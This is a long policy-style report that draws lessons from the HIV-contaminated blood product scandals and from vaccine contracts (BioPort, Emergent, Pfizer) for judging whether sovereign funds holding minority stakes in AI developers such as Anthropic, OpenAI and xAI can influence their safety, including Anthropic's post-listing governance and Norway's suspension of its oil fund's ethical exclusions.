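HCSEC's experience suggests that a state fund could learn a lot about an AI developer without owning much of it, provided the fund could choose its own testers and what they examined, which a board seat would not guarantee.

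## Blood products and vaccines: public producers and public buyers

A faulty blood product or vaccine can kill, and patients can't tell a safe vial from a dangerous one. If public owners care more than private ones about harm to citizens, the difference should show in these industries. In the 1970s and 1980s, public laboratories and private companies made the same medicine for people with haemophilia, and products from both infected patients with deadly viruses. Governments have also bought vaccines from private companies, and these purchases provide evidence on whether a public contract can make a supplier careful.

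### How clotting products spread HIV and hepatitis

People with haemophilia lack a protein that blood needs to clot, usually factor VIII. From the early 1970s, doctors increasingly treated them with concentrates of the protein, which manufacturers extracted from the mixed plasma of many donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. An older treatment, cryoprecipitate, came from only one or a few donors, so it carried less risk, but it was harder to use at home.

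A batch's risk of infection depended heavily on the number of donors. The Infected Blood Inquiry, in *The Report* (2024), found that an average batch of factor VIII at a public laboratory in Oxford contained 192 donations in 1971. By March 1985 England's main public laboratory was using 10,000 per batch. If one donor in 10,000 carried a virus that no test could detect, the smaller batch would have about a 2% chance of containing it, and the larger one a 63% chance.

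Heating a concentrate can kill viruses. Several companies were developing this method against hepatitis by 1978, and by the autumn of 1984 researchers had shown that it also worked against HIV.

### Britain's public laboratory

The inquiry attributed more than 3,000 British deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue. About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, including some 380 children, and three-quarters of the 1,250 have died.

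Britain's National Health Service (NHS) made concentrate from unpaid donors' plasma, mostly at the Blood Products Laboratory in Elstree. In 1973 the government also licensed imports from companies that paid their donors. A British official who had visited one company's laboratories and a Californian blood bank wrote that the donors "do not inspire confidence", but he still recommended a licence. Researchers already knew that paid donors were more likely to carry hepatitis. The inquiry concluded that the licences were a mistake, because Britain's own treatments were safer.

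In December 1974 the government decided that Britain should make all the concentrate it needed. Imports were expensive, and officials feared that foreign companies would start paying British donors. The minister responsible, David Owen, later said he had also worried about hepatitis. Self-sufficiency would have made treatment safer, but the government underestimated demand and put off rebuilding the Elstree laboratory, so England and Wales relied on imports until after 1990.

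Government inspectors who visited Elstree in 1979 found a research laboratory that had grown into a factory, with poor hygiene procedures and too little cold storage. The health department's Medicines Division wrote that if Elstree had been a commercial operation, "we would have no hesitation in recommending that manufacture should cease".

In an internal letter, *Medicines Act Inspection*, Brown (1979) explained why officials let the laboratory continue. It was state-owned, and its "Crown privilege" exempted it from the licensing law. The NHS also depended on its output, which was barely adequate, and any alternatives were scarce and might be no safer. Officials knew of no strong evidence that the laboratory had harmed patients, but Brown found this "of very dubious comfort".

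Officials might also have let a private company stay open if it had been the main supplier, but ministers would have had to decide formally that patients' needs justified an exception. Because of Crown privilege, they did not have to make that decision. Two years later, *Inspection of Blood Products Laboratory, Elstree* (Ayling, 1981) reported that the laboratory "in no way meets the standards expected and found in UK industry". Construction of a replacement began in 1983 and took most of the decade. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that some of the laboratory's products still had no licence because of Crown immunity (Hansard, 1991).

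The laboratory was also slow to adopt heat treatment. It did no research on the method in 1981, when several companies were already preparing to sell heated products. The inquiry thought that with proper government funding from the mid-1970s, Britain could have had a heated concentrate by 1980 or 1981. The heating was designed to stop hepatitis, but it would also have prevented almost all the HIV infections. The delay fits Hart and colleagues' argument that public managers have weak incentives to develop better methods.

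Scotland's public laboratory did better, so public ownership can't be the whole explanation. Scottish officials had planned for rising demand and built a new plant in the early 1970s. From 10 December 1984 the plant issued only factor VIII heated enough to kill HIV, and it recalled older stock. Elstree did not switch completely to heated factor VIII until May 1985, and it did not recall older stock. The health department told doctors only in August that they no longer needed unheated factor VIII.

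Unpaid donors reduced the risk of infection but didn't remove it, and Scotland's change came too late for some patients. In the spring of 1984, one batch from local volunteers infected 15 of the 33 people who received it, according to *UK Infected Blood Inquiry* (Ludlam, 2026).

Ludlam directed Edinburgh's haemophilia centre at the time, and the inquiry criticised him. He disputes one of its main findings, that the government should have halted commercial imports in July 1983. He points out that at least three-quarters of the patients who later tested positive had been infected by then, and that experts thought Britain couldn't supply enough of the alternatives.

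If he is right about the timing, a halt could have spared at most about 300 of the 1,250 people who caught HIV, which would still have been a large benefit. His British evidence on timing comes from a study of only 59 patients. On supply, the directors of the blood centres in England, Wales and Northern Ireland told the inquiry that they could quickly have made more cryoprecipitate, but that no doctor had asked them to.

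Private companies also put patients at risk by withholding information. In July 1985 the American company Armour learned that a patient in London might have caught HIV from its heated concentrate. It did not tell the British health department until February 1986, and the product stayed on sale until October.

### France's transfusion centre

France's state-run National Centre for Blood Transfusion supplied about three-quarters of the country's needs. Steffen (1999), in *Risk and Crisis Management in France*, describes an unwritten policy of national self-sufficiency. Officials believed that products from unpaid French donors were the safest, and they wanted to protect French producers before a European market opened. *French Litigation over HIV and Blood* reports that the patients' association had also called for home production in 1980 because factor VIII was in short supply.

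Self-sufficiency kept safer products out of France, whereas in Britain it would have kept out riskier ones. An American company told the centre's director, Michel Garretta, in May 1983 that it was heating all its blood products, The Independent reported. An official French report on 22 November 1984 established that heating inactivated HIV, according to *La responsabilité sans faute des centres de transfusion sanguine* (2008). In March 1985 the government received a warning that HIV had contaminated almost all the centre's stock, Time reported. Yet in June Garretta, who had warned of the cost of destroying unheated products, wrote that the centre would keep distributing them until they ran out. The health ministry did not order their withdrawal until 2 October.

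France also delayed testing donated blood. An American company had a test available in February 1985, but officials wanted to protect the market for a French one and argued over who would pay. Testing became compulsory on 1 August, which was still earlier than in many countries.

No independent regulator could overrule the centre. Steffen found that the health ministry had left oversight of the blood sector to the sector's own institutions and experts. The ministry therefore relied mainly on the people who made and distributed blood products for advice on whether those products were safe.

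About 1,348 of France's 2,500 registered haemophiliacs caught HIV, according to patients' association figures reported in *French politicians on trial for mass Aids infection* (1999). Garretta, a former blood official, received a four-year prison sentence in 1992. Deseret News' *Ex-blood official gets 4 years in AIDS scandal* (1992) described a trial of doctors who had become bureaucrats and "put their annual budgets above patient care". Garretta argued in his defence that scientists still knew too little about AIDS in early 1985, according to Discover's *Blood Money*.

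The following year France's highest administrative court held the state liable for infections from unheated products after 22 November 1984, because officials had not used their power to ban them. In 1999 a special court acquitted the former prime minister and the former social affairs minister. It convicted the former health secretary but did not punish him.

The delay in 1985 probably caused only a small part of the harm. According to *Justice and the French Court Case* (1994), which defended the French officials, over 95% of infected patients already had the virus before April 1985. That would leave fewer than 70 haemophiliacs infected later. A court-appointed expert estimated in 1998 that France could have avoided almost 300 infections in 1985, but that figure covered the whole year and included people who had received ordinary transfusions.

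### Japan's Green Cross

Green Cross, a private Japanese company, is a useful comparison with the French centre. It kept selling an unheated clotting product called Christmassin after the government approved its safer heated version in December 1985. Prosecutors also accused it of marketing imported American material as Japanese, according to The Pharma Letter's *Japan AIDS scandal industry executives admit guilt*.

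*Drug company bosses jailed for selling HIV infected products* reported that three former presidents of Green Cross pleaded guilty to professional negligence and received prison terms of 16 months to two years. The company had already paid ¥24 billion in damages. Its executives blamed the health ministry for failing to warn of the risks. The ministry had close links with the company, and one of the convicted presidents, Renzo Matsushita, had previously run the ministry's pharmaceutical bureau.

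The courts also convicted a health official, Akihito Matsumura, over the death of a patient who received an unheated product in April 1986. The Japan Times' *Ex-health official guilty in patient's AIDS death* (2001) called this the first conviction of a Japanese bureaucrat for an official decision. The Supreme Court of Japan upheld his conviction in *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2008).

The trial court acquitted Matsumura in the case of another patient, who had received unheated products in May and June 1985, because knowledge of HIV was still limited. Takeshi Abe, a leading haemophilia doctor, was acquitted on similar grounds, according to The Japan Times' *Abe acquitted of negligence in HIV blood-products scandal* (2001). French courts judged conduct in the same months more strictly, but French officials had received a specific warning about their own stock.

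### Did the owner make a difference?

HIV infection rates are weak evidence of which kind of owner was more careful. In 1986, 41% of 2,330 British patients with the most common form of haemophilia tested positive for HIV, according to *Prevalence of antibody to HIV in haemophiliacs in the United Kingdom* (1988). The rate was about 54% in France and roughly 50% in the United States, where patients relied on commercial concentrates (*Evidence of HIV exposure and transient seroreactivity*). But British and French patients also used some imports, and many people caught the virus before anyone had identified it.

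Britain's public laboratories made enough factor IX for patients with a less common form of haemophilia, and only 6% of these patients tested positive for HIV. But factor IX spread HIV much less than factor VIII did in other countries too, so the low rate may have had little to do with public production.

How quickly producers abandoned unheated products is more informative.

| Producer | Owner | Who supervised it | What happened to unheated products |
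|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish laboratory | Public | Government, without ordinary licensing | Replaced and recalled factor VIII from December 1984 |
| Elstree laboratory | Public | Government, without ordinary licensing | Replaced factor VIII by May 1985, without a recall |
| French centre | Public | A ministry that relied on the blood sector's experts | Distributed them until October 1985 |
| Green Cross | Private | A ministry with close links to the company | Sold them after December 1985 |

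The slowest producer was private, but the public producers also varied widely in speed, so the dates don't support a simple ranking by ownership. The French centre and Green Cross were both tempted to use up old stock, the centre to protect its budget and the company to protect its revenue, and neither had a regulator that would promptly stop it.

### The anthrax vaccine factory in Michigan

The state of Michigan owned the only plant licensed to make anthrax vaccine, which the Pentagon bought for its troops. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, oversaw the plant both under state ownership and after it passed into private ownership. Michigan therefore didn't regulate its own plant, but the federal government was both the plant's regulator and its main customer.

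The FDA says its inspections covered the anthrax vaccine 12 times between 1972 and 1998. Inspectors found a number of faults at the factory in the 1990s. On 11 March 1997 the FDA (1997) warned that it would begin to revoke the factory's licences unless managers acted immediately, but it let the factory stay open in the meantime. Michigan's legislature approved the factory's sale that year. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, the factory had lost money every year and needed a large amount of cash.

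The state's managers stopped making the vaccine in January 1998 to renovate the plant. When FDA inspectors returned in February, they found many problems unresolved, and the plant had to quarantine 11 batches of vaccine over suspected contamination (Semiconductor Digest's *FDA gives BioPort thumbs-up*). In September a private company, BioPort, bought the plant and took over the repair plan. BioPort later became part of Emergent BioSolutions.

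The factory's problems continued after the sale. BioPort resumed production in 1999, but it could not release vaccine for routine use until the FDA approved the renovated plant on 31 January 2002, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Anthrax Vaccine* (2002). By then military vaccinations had almost stopped for lack of supplies, as the Associated Press' *Anthrax vaccine maker step closer to supplying Pentagon* (2002) reported.

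The FDA let the plant stay open when Michigan owned it but blocked BioPort's vaccine for more than three years. This difference may not mean the FDA was stricter with the private owner, because BioPort needed fresh approval after a renovation that had begun under the state, and a public owner would have needed it too.

The Pentagon supported the factory throughout. It had invested heavily in the renovation because it feared losing its only source of the vaccine, according to the GAO's *Contract Management* (1999). When BioPort ran short of cash in 1999, the Pentagon also agreed to pay more per dose. The Pentagon could not credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, so the pressure to improve came from the FDA. Even after approving the plant, the FDA tested each batch before releasing it.

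### Emergent's Covid vaccine contract

Emergent also owned a factory in Baltimore that it had built with federal help. In 2020 a federal agency that prepares for health emergencies awarded the company a $628 million contract, according to *Legislators blast Emergent officials at House hearing* (Eglovitch, 2021). The factory was to make Covid vaccines designed by Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca.

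The government had warnings about the factory. In April 2020, FDA inspectors had found weaknesses in its staff training and its precautions against mix-ups. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022) concluded that the Trump administration had awarded the contract despite Emergent's history of serious deficiencies.

In March 2021 Emergent disclosed that AstraZeneca material had contaminated 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. Production stopped for about three months. Congressional investigators later found that in February, just before an FDA visit, employees had removed labels that flagged quality problems in some batches (FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows*).

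The Hill's *Almost 400M COVID vaccine doses destroyed at Emergent BioSolutions facility* reported that poor quality control ruined about 240 million doses in late 2020 and early 2021 and another 90 million later, and that about 60 million more expired in quarantine. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) reported a further 135 million rejected doses, which Emergent had made between August 2021 and February 2022, after the factory reopened. This brought the total losses to 525 million doses.

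Democrats led both committees and had a political reason to criticise a Trump administration contract. But the last 135 million doses were made under President Biden, which suggests the factory's problems didn't depend on which party was in power.

No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent factory hid vaccine troubles from FDA, congressional report finds*. The FDA had not yet cleared the factory to supply vaccines when the contamination came to light, and Americans could get vaccines from other plants. The failure therefore wasted a great deal of money and vaccine but, unlike the blood products, did not infect patients.

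The government kept paying Emergent through the early failures because the contract mainly reserved space on the company's production lines, whether or not the FDA had cleared any vaccine. The government also had few other large factories ready, and it wanted production to start before trials had finished. Paying for capacity in advance was reasonable in an emergency, but the government could have made more of the money depend on passing inspections. It ended the contract in November 2021.

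### Advance purchases in the wider Covid programme

The same federal programme offered other companies better incentives. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, but it would pay only after the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna took less financial risk than Pfizer because it received public money for development and trials as well as an advance order.

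The government also shielded vaccine companies from lawsuits over injuries, except those caused by wilful misconduct. As in the earlier model of safety spending, lower liability gave the companies less reason to be careful. But a company that can't sell a vaccine until it passes a trial still has a strong financial reason to make it safe and effective.

The FDA required large trials before it would authorise a vaccine. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and both vaccines prevented around 95% of illnesses. In October 2020 the FDA also asked for at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half the participants. This made authorisation before the November presidential election very unlikely, and the White House objected.

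An advance order did not guarantee authorisation. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion to develop its vaccine and supply doses, but the FDA never authorised the vaccine for use in the United States.

The FDA was separate from the agency that bought the vaccines, but both belonged to the same health department, whose head answered to the president. The FDA's independence, like that of nuclear regulators, therefore depended partly on officials willing to resist pressure. The vaccine companies helped by publicly promising in September 2020 not to seek approval before they had enough evidence.

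Even large trials can miss rare dangers. In April 2021 American officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, a trial of 40,000 people would probably have included no cases. Because companies were protected from most lawsuits, patients relied on public agencies to keep looking for harm once the vaccines were in use.

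### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Could a separate agency block release? | Other suppliers | What the producer was paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elstree, 1979 | No | Few, and possibly no safer | Running the laboratory |
| French centre, 1985 | No | Foreign companies with heated products | Products, including old stock |
| BioPort, 1998–2002 | Yes | None | Vaccine, plus support before approval |
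| Emergent, 2020–21 | Yes | Several | Mostly reserved capacity |
| Pfizer, 2020 | Yes | Several | Authorised and delivered doses |

The power to block a product's release did the most to protect patients. It kept questionable vaccine from BioPort and contaminated vaccine from Emergent out of routine use, even though the government had put money into both factories. At Elstree, inspectors could only advise the department that depended on the laboratory.

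That power was much easier to use when there were other suppliers. Stopping BioPort nearly halted the military's vaccinations, but Americans had other Covid vaccines when Emergent failed. A government that relied on one national champion's AI model to run public services would have a problem similar to the military's if a test showed that the model was dangerous.

Payment terms affected how much the producer had to lose. Pfizer would have received nothing from its purchase contract if its vaccine had failed, whereas Emergent could earn fees from a factory that wasn't ready. The comparison is imperfect because Pfizer was also a larger and more experienced manufacturer, but it supports the argument for withholding payment until an outsider has checked the product.

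These cases are not a representative sample. The ones in which an agency could block release are all American and more recent than the blood scandals, so the country or the period might explain some of the difference. The FDA also regulated American clotting products in the early 1980s, yet roughly half of the country's haemophilia patients caught HIV. The agency at first had no test for the virus, so its power to block a product was of limited use. A regulator with the power to stop the release of an AI model could also lack tests for the model's dangers.

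## Sovereign funds as minority shareholders in AI developers

A sovereign fund with a small stake in an AI developer has only the powers that its shares and contracts provide, unlike a regulator such as the FDA, which has legal authority to keep a doubtful vaccine off the market. Some people hope these funds will ask for caution, while others expect them only to add money and help developers move faster. By early December 2026, there was plenty of public evidence that these funds were investing, but almost none that they had used their shares to influence safety in either direction.

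### Stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Abu Dhabi's MGX has the widest spread of investments. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that it owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gave the United Arab Emirates more exposure to private AI developers than any other Gulf state. Singapore's GIC was a significant investor in Anthropic's Series F, according to GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025). Five months later, GIC (2026) announced that it had led the next round with the investment firm Coatue. Qatar's QIA joined both rounds and a third in May, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in 65bln funding round*. Hancock wrote that QIA had also invested in xAI in December 2024.

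| Investor | Developer | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | $6.6 billion, October 2024 |
| | Anthropic | $30 billion, February 2026 (co-lead); $65 billion, May 2026 |
| | xAI | $20 billion, early 2026 |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025; $30 billion, February 2026 (lead, with Coatue); $65 billion, May 2026 (co-lead) |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | $13 billion, September 2025; $30 billion, February 2026; $65 billion, May 2026 |
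| | xAI | $6 billion, December 2024 |
| HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | $20 billion, February 2026, of which it supplied $3 billion |

The amounts are for whole rounds, and most of the money came from private investors. Anthropic also named Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant investors in the May round. QIA was not on that list, so its contribution may have been smaller.

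The valuations suggest that sovereign funds' stakes are small. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion after the September 2025 round, $380 billion after the February round and $965 billion after the May round. Investors in the three rounds together bought about a fifth of the company, so a fund that supplied a tenth of every round would have owned about 2% before Anthropic went public.

No public record shows a sovereign fund holding a board seat at any of the three developers, voting against their managers on safety, or negotiating a safety term, though private agreements may contain such terms. When GIC announced its February investment, one of its executives praised Anthropic for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale", but the fund mentioned no conditions. GIC also has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models in use quickly, because in May it became a partner in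 a new firm that helps businesses deploy Claude (GIC, 2026).

State money can still pay for safety work that no investor asked for. Darasha reported that the May round would support more compute, new products, and research on safety and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. But the company chose how to divide the money, and outsiders cannot tell whether the safety budget would have been smaller without the state funds.

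### Why Anthropic first refused Gulf money

Anthropic at first ruled out investment from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic would not accept a Saudi buyer. A company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala still bought about $500 million of the shares, so a Gulf state had a stake before Anthropic changed its policy.

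Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He had originally worried that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. He still worried about this and still opposed building the largest data centres in the Gulf. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its rivals without some of it. He accepted that the decision would enrich people he disapproved of, and called never doing so "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

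Amodei wanted the funds to be purely financial investors but admitted that they could still gain some soft power, because a company hoping to raise more money has a reason to avoid upsetting potential investors. This is the most plausible way for a fund with 2% of a developer to influence it, since it needs neither votes nor a contract. There is no known case of a Gulf fund using this influence at Anthropic. If one did, it might well ask for data centres or early access to models before it asked for more testing.

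The memo also supports the view that state money speeds up AI development. Amodei argued for taking the money because it would help Anthropic stay at the frontier, and Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful developer does more good there than behind its rivals. The money improves safety if that assumption is right, but otherwise it adds another well-funded competitor to the race. Jensen and colleagues' earlier finding that even a subsidy to the more cautious firm can raise the risk is a reason not to assume the better outcome.

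Anthropic now depends much less on any one investor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. It then expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock-market listing and a private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months. If stock-market investors became less willing to fund AI, large long-term funds would regain some of their soft power.

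### What a vote is worth after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had described the company's unusual voting system the month before. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. In the general vote for the other directors, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes.

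According to Zinner's analysis of the final November prospectus, the Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. All the ordinary shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, so the founders can fill those three seats even if every sovereign fund, pension fund and private investor votes against them. Amazon and Google own 28% of the company, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that none of their shares have votes. A fund with 2% of the company in ordinary shares would have about 1.4% of the general vote.

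Outside shareholders can't use their votes to influence Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the existing trustees choose new trustees. This protects Anthropic from an investor who wants it to cut testing, but it also prevents a cautious state fund from forcing it to test more, so safety depends on the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust adds much, because the founders and employees can together overrule it and its members seem to him to make up a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

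The listing also showed that chip and cloud suppliers have more leverage than a sovereign fund. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven buyers, all chip or cloud companies. The new shares carry no general vote, but several of the buyers supply Anthropic under contracts that set when it can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner cautions that nobody has shown a supplier using these contract rights to pressure Anthropic.

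A stock market listing should at least make the size of some stakes public. American rules generally require a prospectus to name holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so smaller investors can go unnamed. But large investment managers must report their American-listed shares every quarter, and the first reports to include Anthropic are due in February 2027. These reports won't show what a fund says in private to the company's managers.

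The listing also made the funds much richer on paper. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, four times its valuation when GIC and MGX led the February round. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) described the Emirati fund's gain. *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (CNA, 2026) reported that the Singaporean fund would keep its holding.

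### One fund, three rivals

MGX's stakes in three competitors could make it more patient than a shareholder in only one of them. Suppose a fund owns 2% of each, and one company delays a model for safety testing and loses $1 billion of profit to the other two. The fund loses $20 million on the first company and gains $20 million on the others, so the delay costs it nothing. The fund would also lose on all three if an accident at one led to strict rules for the whole industry. This is a narrower version of the argument that diversified owners care about the harm their companies do to each other.

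Such a fund could also ask all three developers to slow down together. This matters because, on Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any wider slowdown to cover the industry.

Yet owning stakes in all three developers could make the race between them worse. A fund can put its next billion into whichever developer is ahead, which gives each of them another reason to release an impressive model before the next funding round. Because the fund would still hold the other two if one failed, it can also tolerate risks that would frighten an investor with everything in a single company.

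MGX's record fits either account. It invested in Anthropic while the company's value was rising quickly, as an investor backing a winner would, but it had already invested in OpenAI and xAI and seems to have wanted a share of each. It has not publicly asked the three companies to agree on a delay or a testing standard. Outsiders don't know the sizes of its stakes, so they can't tell whether it would gain or lose when one of the companies takes customers from another.

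An investor that funds rival developers may also lose access to information. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman said that investors with continuing access to the company's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. A fund with stakes in several developers might therefore have to stay passive to keep access to any one developer's confidential information.

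MGX may not act like an ordinary investor. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and Hancock reported that the country wants AI to provide 40% of its GDP by 2031. A government with that target might give up some profit in exchange for chips, data centres and good relations with Washington. In that case, MGX seems to hold stakes in three developers so that at least one will work with Abu Dhabi, which gives it little reason to slow any of them.

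### What Norway's fund asks of AI companies

Norway publishes far more about its fund than Abu Dhabi or Singapore does. The Government Pension Fund Global, or Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, with shares in more than 7,000 companies. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. The fund generally can't buy unlisted companies, so it did not join Anthropic's and OpenAI's private funding rounds and invested in AI mainly through listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's listing makes its shares eligible too.

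In 2023 Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, the fund's chief executive and its head of governance, set out what they expected of companies that develop or use AI. Boards should be accountable for their company's AI and have enough expertise to oversee it. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and should give auditors or regulators enough information to check those explanations. Systems that could do particularly severe harm should have additional controls, and outsiders should verify and regularly audit a company's risk management.

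They also supported comprehensive regulation, and noted that many experts favoured an international oversight body. They argued that a diversified, long-term investor would benefit from clear safety standards and certainty about who is liable for harm. This is good evidence that a state fund can want stricter rules for companies it invests in. But the expectations are not conditions, because they set no test that a model must pass and a company that ignores them doesn't have to return any money.

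The fund can try to influence companies by voting. It cast 108,325 votes at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and held 3,198 meetings with companies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. Very few of those votes could have concerned AI. In February 2024, the fund supported a trade union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with about 37% of the vote, which is high for a defeated proposal. It asked only for disclosure and would not have required Apple to test or delay anything.

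Shareholder votes often can't change the result at the companies that train the most advanced models. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes that give them control, much as the founders' share does at Anthropic. Smith Ihenacho wrote in the fund's report that the fund remains a minority shareholder and doesn't dictate operational decisions. Releasing a model is an operational decision, so the fund's own approach rules out the most direct use of its influence.

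### The suspension of Norway's ethical exclusions

Norway's fund used to have a tougher sanction, which was to sell a company's shares and exclude it from the fund because of its products or conduct. An independent Council on Ethics could recommend exclusion, Norges Bank made the final decision, and both bodies' reasons became public. From 2015 to 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice, according to the Council's own *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

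In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected. A United Nations investigator had also named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on companies with links to the occupation. In October the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the Council was investigating several technology companies. According to IPE, a magazine for pension investors, he argued that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

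On 4 November parliament voted to suspend the exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. Under interim guidelines the Council still investigates companies, but it can no longer recommend selling their shares. It sends its findings privately to Norges Bank, which decides whether to talk to the company, vote against its managers or sell for investment reasons.

Stoltenberg was open about the financial motive. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025), he said the Caterpillar sale had risked becoming a "template" for selling technology shares worth up to $230 billion. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reported that the seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares, and that the fund paid for about a quarter of Norway's budget. Arild Hermstad, the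 leader of the Greens, complained that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want".

The $230 billion was a worst case. The three companies in the UN report accounted for $103 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. A sale would not have destroyed that money, because the fund would have reinvested it. If Norway had sold the full $230 billion of shares and they had then beaten its other investments by five percentage points a year, it would have missed out on about $11.5 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of the fund. Norway's budget rule lets the government spend about 3% of the fund annually, or some $63 billion, so the loss would have been painful but would not have bankrupted the welfare state.

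#### Were the technology shares ever at risk?

Cecilie Hellestveit resigned from the Council on Ethics in protest at the suspension. In Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025), she argued that the technology holdings were never at risk of being sold and that the politicians' decision "had no root in reality".

The Council's record gives her some support. It assessed over 1,000 cases in the period when Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its advice. It looked at whether a company had specially adapted its products for a conflict, which is harder to show for ordinary cloud services than for weapons. The bank could also choose a milder response than exclusion. It put seven companies under observation after the Council had recommended excluding them, and chose to engage with ten others. But the Council was investigating technology companies, and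 few people had expected it to act against Caterpillar. Parliament acted before the Council had made a recommendation on any of the three, so nobody can know what it would have advised.

The motive may have been political as well as financial. Fouche of Reuters reported that some opposition politicians believed the government wanted to avoid angering President Trump, because more than half of the fund's assets are in the United States. The government strongly denies this.

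#### What the dispute means for AI safety

Norway, a rich democracy with a well-established ethics system, suspended a costly rule when it seemed likely to apply to the companies the country depended on most. A state that relied on AI shares for its budget could come under similar pressure over a safety rule. But the dispute was about complicity in war, and nobody accused the companies of releasing dangerous models, so it doesn't show how Norway would respond if a developer in its portfolio skipped its safety tests.

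Returns and ethics would not conflict over AI safety as they did over technology companies' links to the Israeli army. Those links had done little visible harm to the companies' share prices, so selling the shares seemed to bring only financial costs. A fund that depends on returns would have a financial reason to prevent a serious AI accident, unless the danger fell mainly on people outside the company or seemed too remote to affect the share price.

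Suspending exclusions also reduced power over companies less than it might seem, because a company loses no money when an investor sells its listed shares. The larger loss may be the published reasons for exclusions, which told other investors and the public what a company had done.

### The committee's report of October 2026

The review committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. Its main proposals appeared in *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the committee's nine members teaches. The Council would stay independent and keep judging whether a company's conduct was unacceptable, but Norges Bank alone would choose the response. The bank would normally try to change the company's behaviour first and exclude it only if that failed. It would still publish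 which companies it had excluded and why.

The proposals that matter for AI developers concern company size and politics. Roger Schjerva, a public affairs consultant, analysed them in the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?") (Schjerva, 2026). Before excluding a company, the bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broad, global and diversified without it. Schjerva fears this would make the technology giants "too big to exclude", because the committee set no minimum size for the exception. The bank would also consider whether the company's home country might retaliate, which would favour companies from powerful states.

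He also noted that selling a generic product would not normally justify excluding a company, even if a customer used the product for serious abuses. A general-purpose AI model is arguably such a product. If parliament adopts the proposal, a developer whose model helped someone commit an atrocity might stay in the fund unless it had tailored the model for that customer.

Other critics objected that financial considerations could now override ethical ones. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance made this point about the fund's climate rules in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026), the state broadcaster's economics correspondent asked whether a welfare state so dependent on the stock market could still uphold its ethical standards.

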